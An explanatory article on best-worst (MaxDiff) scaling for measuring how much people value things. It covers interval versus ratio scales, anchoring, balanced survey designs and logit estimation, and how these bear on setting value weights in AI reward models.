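# Measuring how much people value things: absolute weights from best-worst choices, and their use in reward learning

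## What best-worst choices reveal about values and what they leave out

Best-worst scaling is a survey method for finding out how strongly people prefer some things to others. A respondent sees a small set of items, called a choice set, picks the best and the worst (or the most and the least important), and repeats this with other sets drawn from the same list. Market researchers often call the method MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. A typical questionnaire shows each person eight to fifteen sets of four or five items, according to *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, a research paper from Sawtooth Software, which sells programs for such surveys. The items can be almost anything that a short phrase can name, such as airlines, wines or policy goals. In a survey about values, each value item is a short statement such as "being honest".

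Psychologists use "value" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Honesty qualifies because it can matter at work, in sport and among friends, but "fighting rising prices" does not, because people's answers about it change with the economy. Schwartz sorts values into ten broad types. Honesty falls under benevolence, safety under security, autonomy under self-direction and enjoyment under hedonism.

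In Schwartz's account, people rank their values against one another, and an action usually promotes some of them at the expense of others. Schwartz (2022) adds that people are rarely conscious of their values until an action has conflicting implications for two that they cherish. A best-worst question deliberately creates such a conflict, whereas a rating scale lets people call every value important, and they tend to do so for nearly all of them. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, randomly assigned members of an Australian consumer panel either to rate Schwartz's values (202 people) or to answer best-worst questions about them (404 people). The rating scale ran from -1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 ("not important") and 3 ("important") to 7. Eight of the ten value types averaged above 3, and four of them tied at 4.36. A best-worst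 score is how often people picked an item as most important minus how often they picked it as least important. These scores separated the ten types more clearly, ranging from 0.40 for benevolence to -0.55 for power on a scale from -1 to +1. The best-worst questionnaire also took 12 minutes less on average.

The method predates its use on values. Louviere dates it to 1987 in *Introduction and overview of the book*, the opening chapter of a textbook he wrote with Terry Flynn and Anthony Marley. He was then at the University of Alberta and wondered what he could learn by asking people for their bottom choice as well as their top one. He gave a small trial task to a doctoral student, Tulin Erdem, but told her he had no idea how it worked. He and Adam Finn published a paper on public concern about food safety in 1992, but academic marketing reviewers rejected his papers on the method for the next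 decade. Market researchers had already adopted it when Marley and Louviere published the mathematical theory in 2005. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, by Lee, Sneddon and colleagues including Schwartz and Louviere, later applied it to a refined list of 19 values. Louviere dislikes the name MaxDiff. Strictly, it belongs to one theory of how people make the two picks, in which they compare every possible pair and choose the pair that lies furthest apart. Most practitioners do not estimate that model.

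### Two people with the same answers

A choice model turns the picks into numbers. It gives each item a utility, and the higher an item's utility, the more likely the person is to pick it as best. The reasoning comes from random utility theory, which assumes that people make errors. Somebody who cares slightly more about honesty than about safety will still pick safety now and then, and somebody who cares far more will hardly ever do so. The frequencies therefore carry information about the size of the gap. In the most common version, the logit model, the chance of picking item *i* as best from a choice set is

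P(*i* is best) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ),

where *u* stands for utility and the sum runs over all the items in the set. For the worst pick the signs of the utilities flip.

Suppose we could directly read the utilities of two imaginary respondents, Ana and Ben, with zero set at the point where a value becomes "important to me".

| | Honesty | Safety | Autonomy | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
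| Ben's utility | -0.5 | -1.5 | -2.5 | -3 |
| Chance of picking it as best (Ana and Ben alike) | 63% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| Chance of picking it as worst (Ana and Ben alike) | 4% | 12% | 32% | 52% |

All four values matter to Ana, but none reaches Ben's threshold. The formula still gives them the same choice probabilities, because it uses only the gaps between items, and each of Ben's utilities is exactly 3.5 below Ana's. Subtracting 3.5 from each utility multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(-3.5), which cancels. Even if Ana and Ben each answered ten thousand choice sets, a statistician would have no grounds for telling them apart.

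Orme (2009) points out in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response* that respondents answering a best-worst question cannot say that all of the items are important, or that none of them is. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this in their instructions, which told the panel that more than one value might be important or unimportant but still asked for one "most" and one "least". Louviere likewise warns that the best option in a set need not be acceptable, nor the worst unacceptable.

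Software commonly sets zero at each person's own average score. This centring gives Ana and Ben the same four numbers: 1.375, 0.375, -0.625 and -1.125. Autonomy now has a negative score although it matters to Ana, and honesty has a positive one although it does not pass Ben's threshold. In the Australian study, achievement, hedonism and stimulation all had average best-worst scores slightly below zero, which could be misread as meaning that they were unimportant. The people who rated the same three types gave them averages of 4.14, 3.58 and 3.29, all above the point marked "important". Lee and colleagues point out that centring a person's ratings may remove true differences, and they credit best-worst scores with avoiding any loss of information. That is too much credit, because a best-worst survey never measures how important the values are to a person overall.

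How much the missing level matters depends on the items. Orme notes that researchers disagree about its practical importance, and that a varied list reduces the problem. A person like Ben is probably rare when the values are widely shared, since most people do think honesty is important. But ratings in the Australian study averaged only 2.97 for tradition and 1.89 for power, so it is an open question whether those types matter to people at all. The same question can arise in policy. Louviere recounts that the 1992 study found that its sample had little concern about food safety, and that it helped to avert a costly public advertising campaign. Best-worst choices alone could show only that food safety worried people less than the other issues on the list.

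### What each kind of number allows

Rankings, utilities and weights use different types of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals, only the order matters. If Ana ranks her four values, we can write the ranks as 4, 3, 2, 1 or as 100, 7, 6, 0, because both record the same order. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, so we can only stretch or shift the scale, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Its zero is a convention, so ratios have no meaning. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so we can only change the unit, as when converting inches to centimetres, the example in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*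 (1996). By Stevens's test, a scale is not a ratio scale if adding a constant to every value does no harm.

Ordinary best-worst utilities fail that test, as the example of Ana and Ben shows, so Lee and colleagues describe their result as an interval-level scale. Such a scale lets us compare gaps. For both respondents, the step from safety to honesty is twice the step from enjoyment to autonomy. But we can't conclude that honesty matters six times as much to Ana as enjoyment does. That figure (3 divided by 0.5) depends on setting zero at "important to me", and dividing the centred values gives a negative number.

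A value weight is the number that multiplies a value's measured fulfilment when a designer adds several values into one reward. Weights need a ratio scale, because a weight of zero must mean that the value does not count. Doubling all the weights does not change any comparison between outcomes, but adding the same amount to each can change which outcome comes out ahead. Rankings need only an ordinal scale and utilities an interval scale. Best-worst choices do not determine where zero is, so someone has to set it to turn utilities into weights.

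Stevens observed that psychologists seldom worry about a true zero, because the traits they measure are usually present in a positive amount that is large compared with how much they vary. Ignoring the true zero does little harm when comparing people's priorities, but it is a problem for anyone who plans to multiply by the scores.

### Why a reward needs more than a ranking

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward, which is a single number. For many tasks, nobody can specify that number directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to ask people which of two responses is better, because they can judge this reliably but cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores the system's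 outputs, and then train the system to score well on it.

A ranking of values is not enough for most decisions, because they depend on how much of each value is at stake. Suppose an assistant has two draft replies. One is slightly more honest, and the other leaves the user much freer to decide and is far more enjoyable to read. The assistant can't choose between them just by knowing that the user ranks honesty first, because the ranking doesn't show how much autonomy and enjoyment would make up for a small loss of honesty.

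In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) apply this point to training language models. They prove that no procedure that uses only judgements of the form "this response is better than that one" can always find the most preferred model, because the same judgements are compatible with different trade-offs. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and its rival has better spelling and style on two others. The rival wins two to one if we count wins. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic gain 0.2, this is the wrong result, since the rival's gains total only 0.4.

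Developers commonly try to recover the missing amounts with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another depends on the difference between their scores. Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people prefer something is a poor measure of how important it is. Nearly everybody prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would score both improvements as equally large. The objection also applies to best-worst utilities, since they come from frequencies. A large gap between honesty and enjoyment shows that Ana very reliably puts honesty first. It measures how much more she cares about honesty only if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake for them, which random utility theory assumes and best-worst answers alone cannot confirm.

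To address this, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for an improvement. They collected these figures for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and a model trained on them predicted held-out figures with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of figure it was tested on, and the payments were hypothetical. Still, the result is some evidence that people can report how strongly they prefer something and that plain comparisons miss part of this information.

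### Three things that "absolute" can mean

Ana and Ben's answers lack what market researchers call "absolute scaling". Orme reports that some clients ask for best-worst scores with this scaling, and that Louviere adds a survey question to provide it. The term covers three separate properties.

With a common zero, every score is measured from the same stated threshold, such as "important to me". Researchers call this threshold the anchor and locate it by asking people which items pass it. An item's anchored score is its utility relative to the anchor, so Ana's four scores are positive and Ben's four are negative.

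A common unit, which would make one point of utility stand for the same amount in Ana's scores as in Ben's, is harder to get. In a choice model, the size of the numbers depends partly on how consistently a person answers, through a multiplier called the scale factor. If Ana had held the same convictions but clicked more carelessly, her utilities might have come out as 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Everything would still matter to her, but each score would be half as large. Whitfill and Slocum use money as their unit and suggest dividing each person's figures by that person's standard deviation. This gives everyone the same spread, even people who feel more strongly than others.

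Comparisons between people require that everyone use "important" to express the same strength of concern. Ben may care about honesty as much as Ana does but reserve the word for matters of life and death. Louviere cautions that many choice models give each person a different zero and unit, which makes it unclear what an average across people means. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by treating the preferences as those of a single developer.

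Orme prefers to call the scores "anchored" because he claims only that they share a common zero. He considers "absolute" an overstatement because response error directly changes the size of the scores, and one respondent's threshold may not match another's. Language and culture may also affect how readily people call things important. Orme acknowledges that asking about a threshold brings back a source of bias that plain best-worst questions avoid, since they have no scale labels for people to interpret differently.

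### "Values" in alignment research

Research on aligning AI systems with human values has mostly ignored these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. But 90% treated values as measurable, which the reviewers understood to mean that values can be recorded as data with negligible loss of precision. Most papers (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

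These percentages describe a selection of prominent work. The reviewers started from four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 that cite them, sorted those by citation count and kept the ones that dealt seriously with value alignment. They don't claim the selection is complete. Two people read each paper, and they agreed about 89% of the time on whether it treated values as measurable but only 75% of the time on whether it defined them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.54 for measurability and a weak 0.22 for definition. The 79% of papers reported to lack a definition is therefore the less reliable of the two headline figures, although most of the papers would still lack one even if that figure were off by a sizeable amount.

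A better scale would not satisfy Smart and colleagues, because they also criticise Schwartz's theory for resolving every conflict between values through one hierarchy of importance. They cite ethnographic work in which what people value shifts with the situation. This criticism applies to best-worst scaling, which assumes that a person can place all the items on a single line. If Ana ranks honesty above safety when she thinks about her friends but below it when she thinks about her children, a single utility for each value will average the two rankings and won't describe either accurately.

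## Choosing the value items and building the choice sets

Ana's ranking of honesty and safety may depend on whether she is thinking of her friends or her children, so a survey designer has to tell her which situation to consider. The designer also has to choose the values, describe them in words most people understand the same way, and group them into choice sets so that no value is compared with weaker alternatives than another.

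### Which values to include

A best-worst survey scores only the values on its list, and each score depends on the other values listed. Schwartz's values are an obvious starting point for research on people's own lives. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how well users think a chatbot can work out their values, uses his refined list of 19, partly because these values stay fairly stable through a person's life and partly because a well-tested questionnaire already covers them. Stability is still an assumption, and Smart and colleagues found that 53% of the alignment papers they reviewed treated values as static, including some that acknowledged that values evolve.

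Researchers who want to know how an AI system should behave usually start from published ethical guidelines. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 principles from a review of 84 such documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, privacy, beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. Honesty is not on the list, although transparency is close to it, so anyone who wants a weight for honesty would have to add it.

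*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) drew on the same review. It left out trust, which overlapped with transparency and accountability, and added system performance because developers often use it to decide which model to release. Overlap is especially harmful in a best-worst survey because when two items with nearly the same meaning appear in the same set, only one can be chosen as best, so both end up looking less important than a single item would.

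But splitting a broad value can be useful. In *Associations Between Personal Values and Regulatory Focus*, Woltin and Sneddon gave 1,932 Australians best-worst questions about refined values. On the scale from -1 to +1, freedom to determine one's own actions averaged 0.20 and freedom to cultivate one's own ideas averaged 0.02, a difference that a single "autonomy" item would have hidden.

Free-text answers can show whether a list of values fits what people care about. The coding instructions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) require evidence from an answer before a value counts as wanted, unwanted or mixed in that answer. But they allow only values specified in advance, so someone still has to read the answers to find values missing from the list.

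### Wording and standpoint

Ordinary respondents often don't understand technical terms. Jakesch and colleagues tested their explanations in four pilot studies with 40 to 160 people each. They replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" and "beneficence" with "social good" because participants didn't understand the originals well, and wrote "human autonomy" so that nobody would think of self-driving cars. Every explanation gave one sentence on what a system with that value does, then an example of what its developers might do to achieve it. Using the same structure matters because a vivid description can attract picks that a dull one would not.

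Wording can also change what a question is about. Carroll and colleagues wrote "designed to be fair in operation" instead of "is fair in operation", to avoid suggesting that an AI system has intentions of its own. Collins, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children*, began every item with "I want to…", as in "I want to be the best" for achievement. This made each item a goal rather than a description of the child's usual behavior.

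Some researchers put several words into one item. In the Australian panel study, Lee and colleagues represented benevolence with "Helpful, honest, forgiving". They chose the three words for each item based on how reliably those words had matched the intended value in 185 earlier studies. The combined item suits a study of benevolence, but a person who values honesty highly and dislikes forgiving has no good way to answer, and the score can't serve as a weight for honesty alone.

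The question has to make clear whose conduct it is about. Lee and colleagues asked what was most and least important "as a guiding principle in YOUR life". Jakesch and colleagues asked which values matter most for AI systems, first in general and then for particular systems, such as a disease predictor and a film recommender. The answers can differ, since Ana may rank enjoyment last in her own life and still want a film recommender to put it first. For a reward model, the question about the AI system is usually the relevant one, and it should name the setting where the system will operate. Carroll and colleagues assigned each of their 829 participants to a medical, financial or educational setting and found that preferences differed meaningfully between settings and between countries.

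The results also depend on who answers. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed 743 people representative of the US population and 175 AI practitioners. The practitioners rated the values as less important on average and chose fairness more often, while the public emphasized safety, privacy and performance more.

### How many items to show at once

Suppose Ana sees honesty, safety, autonomy and enjoyment, and picks honesty as best and enjoyment as worst. Her first pick places honesty above the other three values, and her second places enjoyment below safety and autonomy. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, as *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) points out. Only the order of safety and autonomy is still unknown.

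When a respondent picks the best and worst of *k* items, each pick determines the order of *k* − 1 pairs. Both picks cover the pair made up of the best and worst items, so together they order 2*k* − 3 of the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Items in the set | Pairs in the set | Pairs settled | Share settled | Pairs settled per item read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 1.25 |
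| 5 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 1.40 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 60% | 1.50 |

Larger sets give more information for each item read, but the gains shrink and people have more to compare at once. To settle 35 pairs, a respondent needs twelve sets of three, seven sets of four or five sets of five. Moving from three items to four saves five screens, and moving from four to five saves only two. Four is a common compromise for this reason, although five is also usual. (A larger set is also less likely to lie entirely above or below an anchor, which affects the indirect anchoring question.)

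### A balanced design, written out

If honesty appeared mostly beside enjoyment while fairness appeared mostly beside safety, people would pick honesty as "best" more often simply because the items beside it were less valued. A balanced incomplete block design prevents this. It is "incomplete" because each set, or block, contains only some of the items, and "balanced" because every item appears equally often, as does every pair of items.

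Here is a complete design for seven values in sets of four.

| Set | First position | Second position | Third position | Fourth position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty | Autonomy | Enjoyment | Fairness |
| 2 | Safety | Enjoyment | Fairness | Privacy |
| 3 | Autonomy | Fairness | Privacy | Kindness |
| 4 | Enjoyment | Privacy | Kindness | Honesty |
| 5 | Fairness | Kindness | Honesty | Safety |
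| 6 | Privacy | Honesty | Safety | Autonomy |
| 7 | Kindness | Safety | Autonomy | Enjoyment |

Every value appears four times, and every pair appears together twice. For example, honesty and safety are both in sets 5 and 6. Each value also appears once in each position, so none benefits from always being at the top of the screen. Statisticians call a balanced design with this extra property a Youden design.

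Such designs exist only for certain combinations of numbers. With *v* items and *b* sets of size *k*, where each item appears *r* times and each pair λ times, two conditions must hold:

*bk* = *vr* and *r*(*k* − 1) = λ(*v* − 1).

Both sides of the first equation equal the total number of items shown across all sets, counting repeats (7 × 4 = 28 here). Both sides of the second equal the number of other items shown alongside any one item, again counting repeats (4 × 3 = 2 × 6 = 12). Because of these equations, a small change to the list can require many more sets. With eight values in sets of four, the smallest balanced design shows each value seven times and needs 14 sets, twice as many as with seven values.

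Adding a filler item sometimes makes a balanced design possible. Twenty items can't be arranged in sets of five so that every pair appears together exactly once, because each item would have to appear in 4.75 sets. With 21 items, each appears in five sets. Collins and colleagues had 20 values, so they added an unrelated item about health and removed it before analysing the answers.

Approximate balance is often good enough. Carroll and colleagues could not find a balanced design for their more complicated questions, so they drew the principles at random and checked afterwards that each had appeared about equally often. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had 3,207 words and phrases to cover, so they generated random sets of four in which each term appeared in eight different sets.

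The number of sets depends on how often each item should appear. Sawtooth Software recommends showing each item to each respondent at least once, and preferably two or three times. For 20 items in sets of four, two or three appearances take 10 or 15 sets. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), a study of computer-generated memes, cites a stricter guideline of three to five appearances, or 15 to 25 sets. The stricter guideline makes more sense when the goal is reliable scores for each individual. For group averages, extra respondents can make up for short questionnaires. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that, for the same total number of answers, reliability hardly depended on whether they collected more answers to fewer sets or fewer answers to more sets.

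### Two instruments for Schwartz's values

Lee, Soutar and Louviere presented their Schwartz Values Best-Worst Survey in a journal article, *The best-worst scaling approach* (2008), after trying the method on the Australian panel. The panel version has 11 sets of six items, with each item appearing six times and each pair three times. The balance equations give 11 items, one more than Schwartz's ten types. The survey has the extra item because it splits universalism into social concern and nature, according to *Using Best-Worst Scaling to measure all sorts of things* (2021), slides from a seminar of the Australian and New Zealand Academy of Management (ANZAM).

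To test the survey, Lee and colleagues looked for the circular structure that Schwartz's theory predicts. Neighbouring values on the circle, such as benevolence and universalism, serve compatible goals, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. Opposite values, such as power and universalism, conflict. They used the correlations between values to draw a map on which related values lie close together, then compared the order around the map with the order in the theory. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.99 for best-worst scores and 0.73 for ratings. On the ratings map, achievement and security were on the wrong side of the circle, while on the best-worst map only benevolence was slightly out of place.

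Part of this advantage may come from the arithmetic of the method. A person's best-worst scores add up to zero in a balanced design, so a higher score for one value always means lower scores elsewhere. This produces negative correlations even between unrelated values. But the zero sum doesn't determine which values are neighbours, so the correct order around the circle is still evidence for the survey.

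Lee and colleagues also asked how often people did 20 things that express particular values, two for each type. Raw ratings performed badly. They had 86 statistically significant correlations with behaviours expressing other values, because people who rated one value highly tended to rate them all highly. Best-worst scores had 28 such correlations, but centring each person's ratings reduced the number to 20, so best-worst scores had no advantage over centred ratings. The 2008 article reports further support from several samples, including expected links with ethnocentrism and environmental tourism.

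Lee and colleagues published the more detailed Best-Worst Refined Values scale in 2019, adding animal welfare as a value. It uses a Youden design with 21 sets of five items, in which each item appears five times and each pair appears together once. Three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, supported the refined circle of values and the new value. In the third study, the researchers also compared the scale with a rating questionnaire and with people's behaviour, and confirmed that people gave similar answers when they took the scale again.

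The averages are also similar across samples. Woltin and Sneddon used the scale with two groups of Australians, one of 1,932 people and one of 847, and the average for each of the 20 values differed by at most 0.08 between the groups. Being dependable had the highest average in both groups (0.47), and power over other people had the lowest (-0.58 and -0.61). This is good evidence about the order of values in a population, but much weaker evidence about any single respondent, who sees each pair only once.

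### Ratings or best-worst choices

Best-worst questions prevent people from rating everything as important, a habit called yea-saying or acquiescence. They are also easier to translate because they need equivalents only for "most" and "least", not for a set of scale labels.

The ANZAM slides include an example in which managers judged ten business strategies using both ratings and best-worst choices. All 45 correlations between the ratings were positive, ranging from 0.14 to 0.75, while those between the best-worst scores ranged from -0.31 to 0.14. Yea-saying could explain the positive correlations, but the best-worst scoring method also affects the correlations. If each manager's ten scores add up to zero and the scores for each strategy vary equally across managers, the average correlation is -0.11, whatever the managers think. The two methods ranked the strategies similarly (a correlation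 of 0.88), so a researcher who needs only the average order may gain little from best-worst questions.

The slides also describe surveys about values in China and the United States. When the researchers grouped respondents by their ratings, the groups differed mainly in whether people rated everything high or low. Grouping them by best-worst scores produced four groups with different priorities. ANZAM treats the ratings result as useless, but it could partly reflect real differences between people like Ana and people like Ben, which best-worst questions can't detect.

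Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the clearest direct test of reliability, in which paid online workers judged how positive or negative words and phrases were. They collected the same total number of judgements with each method, split the judgements randomly into halves and compared the resulting rankings. The halves correlated at 0.98 for best-worst and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst needed 30% as many judgements to reach 0.95. The gap was far larger for difficult phrases, such as positive ones containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst and 0.17 for ratings. When workers rated the same term twice, they changed their answer 37% of the time, but the researchers give no matching figure for repeated best-worst answers. English speakers also share the meanings of these words, so both methods were trying to recover a common answer. People's values may differ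 for good reasons, and a higher correlation between halves of a sample is weak evidence of how well either method measures each person.

Sawtooth Software told 350 people the populations of nine European countries and later asked about them in several formats. Best-worst scores put the top, middle and bottom three countries in the right order for 72% of respondents, compared with 65% for ratings. The difference is modest, the company sells best-worst software, and remembering populations is different from judging values.

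Ratings have strengths too. They are easy to answer, work with long lists, and let a person say that two values are equally important or that a value is objectionable. They can also work across cultures. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) analysed answers from 53,472 people to a revised rating questionnaire, which reliably measured 15 of the 19 refined values in the vast majority of groups.

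With the same list of items, best-worst questions will usually take longer than ratings. Sawtooth Software estimates that they take about three times as long. In the Australian panel, however, the best-worst questionnaire was 12 minutes shorter, most likely because it asked for fewer responses. People in the best-worst group made 22 picks among bundled items, while those in the rating group judged 57 separate values.

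In *Evaluating Respondent Burden for Maxdiff Questions*, Gleicher, Fontes and colleagues interviewed 22 people about seven priorities for companies, comparing best-worst questions with ranking and with dividing up a sum of money. Best-worst took 209 seconds on average, ranking 75 and allocating money 83. The researchers emphasise that the time per option shown was almost the same for all three (10 to 12 seconds), but this measure hides the fact that best-worst showed each priority about three times. Respondents gave best-worst the highest difficulty rating, 2.5 out of 5, against 1.9 for ranking. In further interviews with 41 people about more detailed lists, best-worst was never the hardest format and was the easiest for two of the four lists. The study is small and did not include rating scales.

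The most common complaint in those interviews was having to choose between two options that seemed equally important. Gleicher and colleagues see this as an argument for best-worst questions, because people don't have to order the items in the middle. That helps when the tied items are in the middle, but not when Ana considers honesty and safety equally the most important and has to pick one as best.

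Children as young as five can complete a long best-worst questionnaire. Collins and colleagues showed 329 children aged 5 to 12 the 21 sets as short animations. Older children took about 20 minutes and the youngest took 30 to 40. Among five-year-olds, 40% picked the same value as most important at least four of the five times it appeared, compared with 80% of those aged 10 to 12. Random clicking would produce this result for at least one value only about 13% of the time, so many of the youngest children were expressing a real preference. The researchers' looser standard of three picks out of five is much less informative because random clicking would meet it about 70% of the time.

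### Single values, profiles and whole alternatives

All the best-worst surveys described so far use the object case, in which people choose among single items. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, found 53 applications of best-worst scaling in health. Health researchers also use two more detailed kinds of question.

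In the profile case, respondents see a profile of one thing and pick its best and worst features. The profile might describe an AI assistant that admits every mistake, asks permission before most actions and writes dull replies. Each feature is a particular level of a value, and the levels change from one question to the next. The answers show, for example, whether going from "admits serious mistakes" to "admits every mistake" matters more to people than going from dull to lively replies. But people judge each feature separately, so they never have to accept less honesty in return for more autonomy. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* combines the profile case with the object case. Respondents chose among five measures at a time, such as closures lasting 2, 4 or 12 weeks, and could directly compare different lengths of the same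 closure.

They do have to accept such exchanges in the multi-profile case, where they choose the best and the worst of three or more complete alternatives. If Ana prefers a lively assistant that admits only serious mistakes to a dull one that admits them all, her choice shows something about how much honesty she would give up. With three alternatives, the two picks give a full ranking, as *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A* notes. Carroll and colleagues used the closely related discrete choice experiment, in which people choose only the alternative they prefer. They showed two AI systems at a time, each with four of the 11 principles, because comparing systems on all 11 would have been too demanding. Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest overall, but the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

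The object case works best for long lists, and *Assessing patient information needs for new antidiabetic medications to inform shared decision‐making* recommends it for vulnerable patients because it takes less mental effort. But its questions don't specify how much of each value is at stake, and the weights in a reward depend on that amount. A designer with 20 candidate values could use the object case to compare them all, then ask about whole profiles for the few likely to conflict in the system's work.

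## Estimating relative scores from the choices

A completed best-worst questionnaire is a list of picks, such as honesty as best and enjoyment as worst in set 1. The simplest way to turn the list into scores is to count the picks each value received. Choice models also take into account which other values were in the set, and the most elaborate of them uses everyone's answers to help estimate each person's utilities.

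### Counting the picks

As a formula, the best-worst score from the Australian study is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown.

Suppose Ana sees honesty, safety, autonomy and enjoyment together 100 times, and her picks match the chances given for her earlier.

| | Honesty | Safety | Autonomy | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked as best | 63 | 23 | 9 | 5 |
| Picked as worst | 4 | 12 | 32 | 52 |
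| Score | 0.59 | 0.11 | -0.23 | -0.47 |

The scores put the values in the right order but distort the distances between them. Ana's utilities are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, so safety lies halfway between honesty and autonomy. In the scores, the gap between honesty and safety is 0.48 and the gap between safety and autonomy is 0.34, because shares of picks do not rise linearly with utility. A value's count also depends on which other values it appears with. Sawtooth Software's *The MaxDiff System Technical Paper* (2020) states that counts are biased when the design is not perfectly balanced, which is usually the case in practice.

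Ties are also a problem in real questionnaires. If a person sees each item four times, only nine scores are possible. In *MaxDiff Analysis*, Orme (2009) examined answers from 287 people who had each completed 15 sets of five items, drawn from a list of 15. He used scores from the first 12 sets to predict the picks in the other three. For 22% of the people, two or three items tied for first place. Even so, counts predicted 63.0% of the picks, compared with 20% for guessing. Hierarchical Bayes, the most elaborate method he tried, predicted 64.2%, or about 21 more correct picks out of 1,722. Orme cautions that this measure is hardly able to distinguish good models from mediocre ones. His result supports using counts for a quick look at priorities, but it provides little evidence about whether they get the distances between items right, and weights depend on those distances.

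### Separate models for the best and the worst pick

The logit model replaces shares with utilities. Its formula for the worst pick is the one for the best pick with the signs reversed:

P(*i* is worst) = exp(-*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(-*u*ⱼ)

The analyst doesn't know the utilities, so a computer searches for the ones that make the observed picks most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation. Each formula includes every item in the set, so the method accounts for how strong each item's competition is and does not need a balanced design.

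The formula for the best pick assumes that the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is in the set, which fails when items overlap. Suppose the designer adds "truthfulness" to Ana's set, with the same utility as honesty. Under the formula, the chance that she picks safety as best falls from 23% to 14%. But Ana would probably pick truthfulness mostly in place of honesty, so the chance that she picks safety would stay close to 23%.

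Using both formulas together also assumes that people choose the worst item using the same utilities as for the best, with the signs reversed. Sawtooth Software reports that utilities estimated from worst picks alone are usually similar to those estimated from best picks, but can differ significantly. Some academics doubt that worst picks belong in a logit model.

*Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (de Palma and Kilani, 2023) proves that the two formulas cannot both hold under the natural assumption that Ana reports the top and bottom of a ranking that varies a little from one occasion to the next. The only exception is when all the items are equally likely to win. If Ana's best picks follow the logit formula, the result implies that she would pick enjoyment as worst 58% of the time, while the reversed formula gives 52%. The difference is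 modest in her case, but it means that the pair of formulas is a convenient approximation and not a consistent account of how anyone chooses.

Another difficulty is that we can't treat the two picks as independent, because the questionnaire doesn't allow the same value to be picked as both best and worst. If the picks were independent, the chance that Ana picks honesty as best and enjoyment as worst would be 0.631 × 0.523 = 0.330, but there would also be a 0.108 chance that she picks the same value as both.

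According to de Palma and Kilani, most software models the picks in sequence. The best pick comes from the whole set and the worst from the remaining items, so the same item can't be picked as both. Once Ana has picked honesty as best, the chance that she picks enjoyment as worst rises from 0.523 to 0.547, and the chance that she makes both picks becomes 0.631 × 0.547 = 0.345.

### The best-worst pair as a single choice

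Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, developed several classes of model for these picks. One of them, the maxdiff model, treats the best and worst items as a pair that the person chooses in one step:

P(*i* is best and *j* is worst) = exp(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*u*ᵣ − *u*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items *r* and *s* in the set. A set of four has 12 such pairs. For honesty as best and enjoyment as worst, the top of the fraction is exp(3 − 0.5) = 12.18. The 12 terms at the bottom add up to 32.92, so the probability is 0.370.

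We can get the same number from the independent picks by removing the impossible outcomes, where the same item is both best and worst, and rescaling the rest: 0.330 / (1 − 0.108) = 0.370. This makes the model more plausible than it looks, because people don't have to compare all 12 pairs, which hardly anybody does. A person who picked the best and the worst independently, and started again whenever both picks were the same item, would produce exactly these probabilities.

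| Model | What it assumes about the two picks | Chance of "honesty best, enjoyment worst" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent picks | Neither pick affects the other, so one item can be both | 0.330 |
| Best, then worst | The person removes the best item before picking the worst | 0.345 |
| Best-worst pair | The person chooses one pair of different items | 0.370 |

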